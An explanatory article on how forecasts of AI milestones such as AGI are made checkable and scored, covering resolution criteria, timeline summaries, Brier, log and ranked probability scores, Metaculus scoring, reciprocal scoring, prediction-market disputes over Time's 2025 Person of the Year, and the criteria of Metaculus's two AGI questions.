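# How forecasts of near-term AI milestones are defined and scored

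## What makes a forecast checkable

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually concern when a system will reach a milestone, such as passing a particular exam, doing a particular job, or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has several incompatible definitions, most of which describe a system that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Researchers make these forecasts in surveys, executives in interviews, and bloggers in scenarios. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, users post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs.

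These forecasters disagree a great deal, and it often stays unclear who was right because nobody wrote down what would count as being right. A forecast is checkable when people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it came true. Operationalisation is forecasters' term for turning a vague claim into an observable, dated event. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the outcome, and the resolver is whoever applies them.

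### From a slogan to a question

The claim "transformative AI is coming soon" is hard to check even when people agree on a definition. Transformative AI originally meant AI that precipitates a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution (some definitions use a rate of economic growth instead). Two people can accept this definition and still argue indefinitely over whether today's chatbots are the start of such a change or part of an ordinary software boom. The word "precipitates" is also ambiguous. If this year's AI would transform the economy over ten years without further progress, and next year's AI would do it in one, it is unclear which of them precipitated the change.

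A checkable forecast needs an event that people can recognise. In the discussion *AI Timelines*, for example, three forecasters estimated when 99% of currently fully remote jobs will be automatable. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years; Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13; and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40. Their estimates differ widely, but all three were answering the same question.

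The 99% is the threshold, and its exact value matters. At 100%, the answer depends on whichever unusual job proves hardest to automate, which may have little to do with AI progress in general. The threshold also needs to specify how well the work must be done and at what cost, since a system that does an accountant's job for a hundred times an accountant's salary would have little effect on accountancy.

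A checkable forecast also needs a date. "Soon" feels clear while the speaker and the audience roughly agree on what it means, but that shared understanding fades. In 2010, a group of economists and investors warned in an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, that his bond purchases risked inflation. They gave no date, so anyone who later wanted to call them wrong first had to argue about how long to wait.

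A date still leaves the question of where to look. "Automatable" describes a capacity, and employment figures are a poor guide to it, since firms may keep workers they could replace or dismiss workers for unrelated reasons. The forecast therefore needs a source (a dataset, a publication, a test), a resolver to read it, and rules for the awkward cases. With all of these in place, the slogan might become:

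> By 31 December 2030, a trial will show an AI system matching or beating the median worker in at least 90% of 200 fully remote occupations, while costing no more than the worker's pay. A panel of three named labour economists lists the occupations before forecasting opens and later decides the outcome by majority vote, using published results. The system need not be on sale, but it must work without human help during the task. If nobody publishes such a trial by 30 June 2031, the panel annuls the question.

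Annulling a question means cancelling it without scoring anyone. The result is ugly, and it is also a different claim, because an AI system could pass this trial without transforming anything, since firms might be slow to buy it.

Ronald Howard proposed a test for whether a question has been rewritten precisely enough. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson, 2026) calls him a founder of decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can see every future fact, including the contents of any document, but who has no judgement and will not guess what a questioner meant. A question passes if she could answer it immediately. "Is transformative AI coming soon?" fails because she would have to ask what "transformative" and "soon" mean. She could answer the 2030 version by looking up the trial and reading the panel's verdict. Without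 a panel, she might get stuck because she would have to decide for herself what "human help" covers.

Howard (2004) pointed out in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)* that the clairvoyant cannot provide probabilities. She already knows whether the event happens, so she has no uncertainty to report. A probability describes the forecaster's information. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, the clairvoyant can tell us whether AGI arrives by then, but not whether 30% was the right probability. Judging the probability requires a scoring rule and, usually, many forecasts.

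### Vague odds and vague dates

Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, advocated putting numbers on odds. In March 1951 the Board issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his Board colleagues, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

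The estimate named an event and a date, so anyone could see at the end of 1951 that no attack had come. But nobody could grade it, because the same sentence was a fairly good forecast from a Board member who meant 20% and a bad one from a member who meant 80%.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. The table has no phrase for odds between 12% and 20%. Kent also wanted "possible" to be used without adjectives, and only for things whose odds nobody could estimate.

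Kent called the colleagues who resisted a fixed vocabulary "the poets". They argued that it loses the nuance of expressions like "may well", and that many readers will take away only a general impression however exact the writer is. Kent conceded the point about readers but deplored it. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* supports his view that there was a problem. Intelligence readers broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but disagreed a lot about much of the rest. Heard's *Review War and Chance* notes that by 1964 Kent had campaigned for a common vocabulary at the CIA for 14 years without success. The poets' case is weaker when the aim is to check the forecaster afterwards, because a percentage can be scored even if it suggests more precision than the forecaster has.

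When somebody says they have "a two-year timeline" for AGI, the two years could be any of several summaries of their beliefs, such as the mode, median or mean, and these can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first year from now, 20% in the second, 12% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 1% in each of the 38 years after that, with a 10% chance that it never arrives. Her mode, the most likely year, is the second. Her median, the point at which the running total passes 50%, falls in the fourth year. Her mean, if she counts only the futures in which AGI arrives, is a little over eleven years.

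If a forecaster puts a 10% chance on AGI never arriving, her mean number of years until arrival is undefined, because "never" has no number of years. If she enters infinity for it, the mean is infinite, even if the chance of never is one in a million. She still has a median date as long as she thinks arrival is more likely than not. Someone who puts 60% on never has no median date, but can still give a lower percentile, such as "a 10% chance by 2030". Koby Lewis makes a similar case in a short LessWrong post, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* According to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis considers the median or another percentile more common and practical, partly because the expected value breaks down if AGI may never arrive.

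In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project, the group behind the April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress *AI 2027*, objects that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its old modal (most likely) year with newer figures based on medians. When a forecaster's beliefs have a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median, so such a comparison can show a delay where there was none or exaggerate a real one. The group grants that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. Under another of its posts, a reader asked why the group expected AGI before a superhuman coder, which seemed backwards. The dates appeared in that order because Kokotajlo's 2029 for AGI was a mode and his 2030 for the coder was a median.

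### How questions fail

Even a question with a date and a number can be hard to check, most simply because people read one of its terms differently. If a question asks when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level "using no hardcoded knowledge", one reader might think a built-in physics simulator breaks the rule, while another might think it is allowed. Some definitions make one term precise but leave others vague. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. A question writer can set t to a minute or an hour, but still needs a list of tasks to make "most cognitive tasks" precise.

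Clear terms don't make a forecast checkable if its rules don't cover the actual outcome. Suppose a question resolves "yes" when a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. An article then reports that the software makes fewer errors on recordings of personnel meetings but more on most other kinds of speech. Either answer would be defensible, so the resolver has to invent a rule that forecasters never saw.

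The deeper problems concern the proxy, the measurable outcome used in place of what the forecaster cares about. If E is the event of interest and Y is the proxy being met, then P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) are both close to 1 for a good proxy. This means the proxy is almost always met when the event occurs and rarely met when it doesn't.

A forecasting question can resolve "yes" without the event it was meant to capture. Suppose a question asks whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the US government took over General Motors to rescue car manufacturing, a literal reader could resolve the question "yes", because General Motors has had a self-driving research division. The same problem is harder to notice with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Developers try many systems on the same test, and the top scorer may owe part of its score to a good fit with that particular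 test rather than to the skill the test was meant to measure.

A forecast can be scored as wrong even when the technology it anticipated exists. Imagine a forecaster in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 a program will learn to play superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by self-play, and the same method would very plausibly work for Othello. But if nobody builds the Othello version, the prediction fails as worded, although the forecaster was right about the technology. Forecasters who anticipate this problem will focus on who might want to work on Othello rather than how hard it is. The Angry Birds question has a similar problem, since few teams took much interest in the yearly competition.

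Some questions give forecasters a reason to lie, even under a proper scoring rule, which normally rewards honest probabilities. If the question is whether the world will end next year, a forecaster does best to give the lowest probability allowed, because forecasters can receive points only if the world doesn't end.

Removing these faults tends to push question writers towards things that are easy to look up, which are often the least important. It is easy to settle whether a model scored above 70% on a named test by a given date, but people argue about whether the score means anything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* illustrates this with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement concerns how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, so they could agree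 on next year's scores and remain decades apart on AGI. Scores still provide some evidence about timelines. In the same forecasts, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster benchmark gains, so a slow year should make them somewhat less confident in that expectation.

### Shared standards

Writing good criteria takes time, and question writers often repeat each other's work. Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was meant to reduce this repetition by offering standard definitions of terms that AI questions need. A writer adopts a definition by adding a tag with a version number to the question. Version numbering, which is borrowed from software, means that a better definition written in 2022 would not change the meaning of a question from 2020. One sample question asks whether a superhuman StarCraft agent, trained on less than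 $10,000 of publicly available computing, will exist by 2025. The sample tags refer to versions 1.0.4 and 2, which have not been released; the latest release is 0.3.0.

Definitions can't settle every case, and Parallel also ran an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of technical researchers who volunteered to judge hard cases for any forecasting project. A council can judge questions that can't be answered from documents, such as whether, in the Othello case, the technology of 2020 would have been enough, given stated resources, had anyone tried. It can also judge whether success on a new benchmark is as impressive as success on an old one that researchers have dropped.

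One question about high-school mathematics asked whether a neural network would reach 70% on an exam by 2021. It could resolve "yes" in any of three ways: a credible report of that score on a specified set of problems, an expert council's judgement that a competent lab could very likely build such a model if it tried, or the council's judgement that a model had done equally well on a different benchmark. Allowing all three greatly reduces the risk that the question resolves "no" even though the capability has arrived. It does less to address models that overfit the test, and it adds uncertainty because forecasters must also predict the council's judgement. The trade is reasonable only if the council's opinion closely follows the facts rather than fashion.

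In a newer approach, AI systems draft the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus revenue forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500. AI agents with web access read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in all. Other agents then added precise criteria. Separate checkers rated every question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer online, and the team kept only questions with the top rating on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those drafted.

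Several months later, another set of agents resolved the questions. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and judged that 3 needed annulment. From this the team estimated an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% historically for the human-written questions on Metaculus. The estimate is higher than 3% because the team added a cautious starting assumption to the raw count, which turns 3 in 100 into 4 in 102.

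The comparison is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak. The 95% interval around the 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Outside forecasters who rated a sample of the questions before resolution rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The agents also annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, when the estimated rate would imply nearly 60, and they missed two of the three bad questions in the hand-checked sample. They had particular difficulty confirming that something obscure had not happened, such as an addition to a US sanctions list, because an empty search result proves little.

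The questions also differ from those in long-range AI forecasting. All of them resolved within about eleven weeks, between mid-October and the end of December 2025. None of the twelve topic groups, which include court cases, hurricanes and macroeconomics, is devoted to AI, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news articles steer the system towards current affairs and away from science and technology. It is still unclear whether the method could produce a good ten-year question about transformative AI.

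### The Person of the Year contracts

In December 2025 Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, and prediction markets had to decide which bets had won. Lockwood (2026), in *The limits of prediction markets*, reports bets of $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on Kalshi. Customers could bet on "AI" or on individuals such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, but nobody had anticipated Time's exact phrase. According to Axios' *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025), Polymarket's odds on 2 December were 39% for artificial intelligence and 27% for Huang.

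The facts were public and undisputed. Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) describes the two covers Time released. One shows eight technology leaders, including Musk and Huang, sitting on a steel beam, and the other shows scaffolding around the giant letters "AI". According to Futurism, people who had bet on "AI" pointed out that the letters were on the cover and in the title. Other bettors replied that Time was never going to name AI itself.

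Both companies ruled that "AI" had lost, according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*, which reports more than $6 million in bets on that option on Polymarket alone. Briefly's *Kalshi users are in an uproar* quotes Polymarket's explanation that the market concerned the person or thing Time named, not what the cover depicted.

Prediction markets on TIME's 2025 Person of the Year settled bets on individual people differently. According to AllMind AI, Polymarket paid out on "Other", while Kalshi paid customers who had backed Musk, Huang, the OpenAI chief Sam Altman and other named individuals. On the play-money site Manifold, the user in charge of *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* gave 12% each to Huang, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and 51% to "Other" (the posted shares total 99%). A bet on Huang therefore won on Kalshi,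 lost on Polymarket and earned about an eighth of a full payout on Manifold.

Some of this comes down to wording, since each market had its own rules. Manifold's, for example, called for an even split if several options turned out to be true. But someone first had to decide whether naming a group also names its members, and the user in charge decided that it does, using Wikipedia's list of past winners as a guide. Howard's clairvoyant could have described both covers a year in advance but would still have needed to be told whether Huang counted as a winner.

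Prediction markets also differ in how they settle disputed outcomes. According to the copy of Lockwood's essay on interest.co.nz, Polymarket sends controversial cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, while Kalshi has no formal dispute system and cites "dedicated rules" that it does not specify. Anyone who bought a Huang contract in November had to predict both what Time's editors would choose and how the people settling the contract would read the rules.

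## How dated forecasts are scored

After a resolver decides what happened, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Without a formula, it is easy to see that a 99% forecast was good if the event happened, but harder to grade a 40% forecast for something that didn't happen, or a forecast that spreads its probability over several years.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, estimate when an AI system will cross some threshold. Each gives the probability that this will have happened by the end of each year from 2026 to 2030. A expects it fairly soon, while B gives a 70% chance that it will happen after 2030 or never. The system crosses the threshold in 2029.

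| By the end of | A's probability | B's probability | Happened by then? | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.10 | 0.02 | No | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| 2027 | 0.40 | 0.08 | No | 0.1600 | 0.0064 |
| 2028 | 0.60 | 0.15 | No | 0.3600 | 0.0225 |
| 2029 | 0.75 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.0625 | 0.6084 |
| 2030 | 0.85 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.0225 | 0.4900 |
| Mean | | | | 0.123 | 0.226 |

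### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

> Brier score = (p − y)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A's forecast of 0.40 for 2027 scores (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. Over the five dates, A averages 0.123 and B averages 0.226, so A wins. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, only a little worse than B.

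The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and so might forecast something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figure most people now use for yes-or-no questions. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

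To see why the score removes the temptation to shade a forecast, suppose A believes the probability is q but reports p. She will score (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so she expects

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) part depends only on what she believes, so her report can't change it. The (p − q)² part is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise. If A believes the probability for 2027 is 0.40, she expects a score of 0.24 if she reports 0.40, 0.28 if she reports 0.20, and 0.40 if she reports 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if an honest report gives a better expected score than any other report.

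Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the actual outcome, with higher scores being better. Under that rule, A would expect 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 from reporting an honest 0.40, but 0.60 from reporting zero. Anyone whose belief was below 50% would do best to report zero.

### Scoring a whole timeline

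The total of the Brier scores over the five dates, 0.615 for A and 1.128 for B, is the ranked probability score:

> RPS = (F₁ − y₁)² + (F₂ − y₂)² + … + (Fₙ − yₙ)²

Here Fₖ is the stated probability that the event will have happened by date k, and yₖ is 1 if it had happened by then and 0 if it hadn't. The forecast for each date is scored with a Brier score, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe for every date.

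Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, extended the idea from a few rungs to every possible value, and published the work in 1976 as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. They pick an arbitrary point, score the yes-or-no forecast that the true value falls at or below it, and then add up the scores over all such points. The sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score:

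> CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − y(t))² dt

The CRPS of a date forecast is in units of time. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS equals the distance between that date and the true one, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. The same is true of the yearly ladder, so a forecaster who had named 2028 with certainty would have scored 1 for being a year early, slightly better than B's 1.128.

Whoever runs the contest can choose the rungs and give some more weight. Matheson and Winkler show that forecasters should still report honestly, but the choice of rungs and weights can affect who wins. If the ladder above ran to 2035 instead of stopping at 2030, every extra rung would count as a "yes", and B would probably fall further behind on each.

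The log score uses only the probability of what actually happened:

> log score = ln p(outcome)

A gave 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 to the year 2029, and B gave 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. Their log scores are ln 0.15 ≈ −1.90 and ln 0.07 ≈ −2.66. A higher log score is better, so A again scores better than B. The log score is also strictly proper.

The log score gives no credit for near misses, however. If the event had happened in 2030, A would still have won on the log score, with 0.10 to B's 0.08, but B would have won on the ladder, with a mean of 0.114 to A's 0.223. A had put 75% on the event happening before 2030, which would have worsened her score at several dates. Matheson and Winkler suggest that ignoring nearby probability is a defect, although some statisticians think that only the probability close to the true value should count. The ladder seems better suited to AI timelines, since a forecast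 that is off by one year is much better than one that is off by twenty.

The log score distinguishes between forecasts of rare events better than the Brier score does. Suppose something happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences.

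### Scoring before the event has happened

A ended with the better score but did not take the lead until 2029. At the end of 2027, only two of the five dates had settled, and the milestone had not been reached by either. A's average score for those two dates was 0.085, and B's was 0.003. A year later the gap had widened, with A at 0.177 and B at 0.010, and B looked like a much better forecaster.

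Statisticians call such data censored. The event has not happened yet, so they know only that its date lies in the future, and they can score only part of the forecast. Early scoring favours forecasts of later dates because, on each date that passes without the event, the lowest probability scores best. A forecaster who had given 0% throughout would have beaten B as well.

Early scoring can still be proper. If the organisers fix the scoring dates in advance, A does best on average by reporting what she believes, because the event might have happened in 2026. But even if A's probabilities had been exactly right, there was a 60% chance that the event would not happen by the end of 2027, leaving B ahead. In the other 40% of cases A would have led by a much wider margin, but with a single event people see only one of these outcomes.

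The interim scores also make the evidence look stronger than it is. B gave a 92% chance that the milestone would not be reached by the end of 2027, and A gave 60%. The evidence therefore favours B by a factor of 0.92/0.60, or about 1.5, which is fairly weak, even though A's Brier score is 25 times B's.

The opposite bias appears when people score only the events that have happened. Listing the AI milestones reached so far and checking who predicted them tends to favour forecasters who expect everything soon. Their failed predictions are left out because they concern milestones that nobody has reached.

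### What ambiguity costs

So far the outcome has been clear. Now suppose that the criteria allow a strict reading and a loose one, and that a forecaster gives the event a 0.3 chance under the strict reading and 0.8 under the loose one. If she thinks the resolver is equally likely to choose either, her honest answer is

> 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Her forecast is partly a prediction of how the resolver will read the question, though readers may take it as her opinion about AI. Someone with the same views about AI who was 90% sure of a strict reading would report 0.35. If the resolver then reads the question loosely and rules "yes", her Brier score is 0.20 and the other forecaster's is 0.42. The difference comes entirely from their guesses about how the resolver would read the question.

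Ambiguity also makes everyone's expected score worse. If the forecaster knew in advance which reading would apply, she would expect a Brier score of 0.21 under the strict reading and 0.16 under the loose one, or 0.185 on average. Since she doesn't know, she expects 0.2475. The extra 0.0625 is more than half the final gap between A and B, and she can't reduce it by learning more about AI.

Annulling ambiguous cases also changes the forecast. Suppose that anything meeting the strict reading also meets the loose one. The forecaster then sees a 30% chance of a clear "yes", a 20% chance of a clear "no" and a 50% chance of an outcome that meets only the loose reading. If the resolver annuls the question in that last case, the forecaster should report 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, the probability of "yes" given that the question is not annulled. The correct forecast rises from 0.55 to 0.60 even though her views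 about AI haven't changed.

### Metaculus's scores

Metaculus builds its scores on the log score but rescales it, since its users found a score that is always negative unintuitive. The baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats every outcome as equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus uses the formula

> baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. On whether the threshold falls by the end of 2029, A's 0.75 earns about +58 and B's 0.22 about −118. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

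The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the same question. If A and B were the only forecasters on the 2029 question, A would get about +123 and B about −123. Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus keeps both scores for different purposes. Users can usually earn a positive baseline score with some effort, since a flat forecast is easy to beat. The peer score adjusts for how hard the question was.

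Both scores are normally averaged over the whole time a question is open. A prediction stands until the user changes it, and the time before a user's first prediction counts as zero. A spot score uses only the prediction standing at one moment, usually when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of its users' forecasts. Metaculus hides this median at first on many tournament questions, because users could otherwise get a decent score by copying it.

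Averaging scores over time creates a censoring problem. A question about whether AGI arrives before 2040 can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the end. If the average stopped at resolution, a user could game the score by starting near 100%, since any early resolution must be "yes", and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by including the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date in the average, with a score of zero.

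In Metaculus's example, Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing his job immediately. If he passes, he still has a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without the zeros, an honest forecaster expects a baseline score of +36, while someone who starts at 99% and then drops to 5% expects +68. With the zeros, the honest forecaster expects +56 and the other expects +48.

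This protection can make good forecasts look mediocre. Suppose a forecaster says 90% from the first day of a ten-year question that resolves "yes" after two years. She earns about +85 for two years and zero for the other eight, an average of +17. The median baseline score for yes-or-no questions on the site was also +17 as of November 2023.

### When the outcome is too far off

None of these rules helps much with questions that resolve in 2100 or questions about what would have happened under a different policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters against each other instead. Organisers recruit people with strong track records and split them into two teams that work separately. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other team to work carefully, their best guess at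 its median should also be their best guess at the truth.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the team tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have answers, on topics such as Covid vaccinations, commodity prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary Brier scoring with incentives, or to a control group with no scoring. The reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, with no statistically significant difference, and both were more accurate than the control group.

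In a follow-up, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths. Nobody can observe the deaths that a policy prevented, so these questions had no answers to check. The two teams' estimates were close. Astral Codex Ten compared their ranking of the policies with that of a leading study and found it broadly reasonable, but noted that a match would be weak evidence because the forecasters could have found the study and reported its results.

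The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement whether or not the agreed answer is true. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster would gain by changing their answer alone. The researchers propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious. If everyone also expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do the work to match that person.

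This method discourages laziness better than it guards against shared mistakes. If both teams held A's view of AI, or both held B's, everyone would score well regardless of when the threshold was reached. The experiment tested questions with plenty of public data, where careful people can find the same facts. When they forecast AI in 2060, they may instead agree because they have read the same few essays.

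Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are less likely to miss a piece of information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things, so the chance that they all miss an unusual argument about AI could be much higher.

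Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend the method for long-range scenarios and argue that better forecasts would be very valuable even if they improved only for the next one to five years. Astral Codex Ten discusses another approach, in which today's forecasters predict a market's forecast five years from now, forecasters in that market predict the next market's forecast, and so on until the question resolves. Forecasters at each step would at least have to anticipate new evidence, but until the final step they would still be predicting opinions.

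### How many questions make a track record

A beat B on one event, which says little about which of them is the better forecaster. Each forecast gets only one outcome, and Bosse and colleagues note that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time.)

Distinguishing a better forecaster from a worse one can take hundreds of questions. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. After ten independent questions, the worse forecaster still has a 35% chance of being ahead. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after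 about 340 questions.

Weather forecasters can collect many cases fairly quickly. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened, grouping them into five probability bands. Forecasters of major AI milestones may see only a few outcomes in a year.

They also can't fill the gap by pooling scores from people who answered different questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons mix up a forecaster's skill with how predictable the events were. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure how much a forecaster improves on a reference forecast such as the historical average. But skill scores are generally not proper, meaning a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. With the Brier skill score, this advantage becomes negligible only as the number of independent forecasts grows.

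The lack of independence between AI questions is an even bigger problem than their small number. All ten Brier scores for the five dates in the table depend on a single fact, the year of the event. Questions about different benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and the automation of programming are less obviously linked, but they all depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is quick, forecasters who expected rapid change will score well on most of them.

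A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If the differences between two forecasters' scores have an average correlation of ρ across n questions, the questions carry about as much information as

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of further questions would bring the total above 2.

In tournaments, Metaculus can give less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. It ranks forecasters by their total peer score and pays those with positive totals in proportion to the square of their total. It describes this method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. With only a few closely linked AI questions, a forecaster might improve her chances of a large prize by answering every question as if progress were certain to be fast. If she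 is right, squaring makes her large total worth far more than a modest one, and if she is wrong, she wins nothing, no matter how low her score is.

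## Metaculus's two questions on general AI

People who quote "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" usually mean one of two questions. One is when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and the other is when the first "general" one will. Both define the milestone as a basket, meaning a set of very different tests that a single system must pass. Each has at least 1,800 forecasters, and neither had resolved by October 2026.

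### The two baskets

The weak question opened on 18 January 2020. Under the criteria in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a "single unified software system" must be able to:

- consistently pass the kind of Turing test used to award the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
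- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The general question followed in August 2020. According to the copy from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine;
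- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that people can read;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer.

Metaculus has edited both questions. Early versions of the weak question applied its four tests to "an artificial general intelligence", while the current version says "AI system", so an old Metaculus date for AGI may refer to either question's tests. The general question once required at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average, but by March 2026 Metaculus had dropped the 75% minimum.

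The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author, listed on the site only as Anthony, and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date will be the day the system and its capabilities were first described in public, even if the judges accept it much later. The general question can resolve in the same ways, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria.

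### A Turing test without a contest

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest based on this test. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, in which ten judges talked to six programs and four people. The judges were recruited through a newspaper advertisement and chosen because they had no special expertise in computer science. The organisers knew that no program could pass Turing's original test, so they made the format easier.

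Later finals were harder. According to the 2023 LessWrong essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning a bot and a human, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail, because if each judge could only guess, the chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 11/16, or about 69%. It is unclear how a system could "reliably" pass a test that depends so much on chance, unless someone ran it many times.

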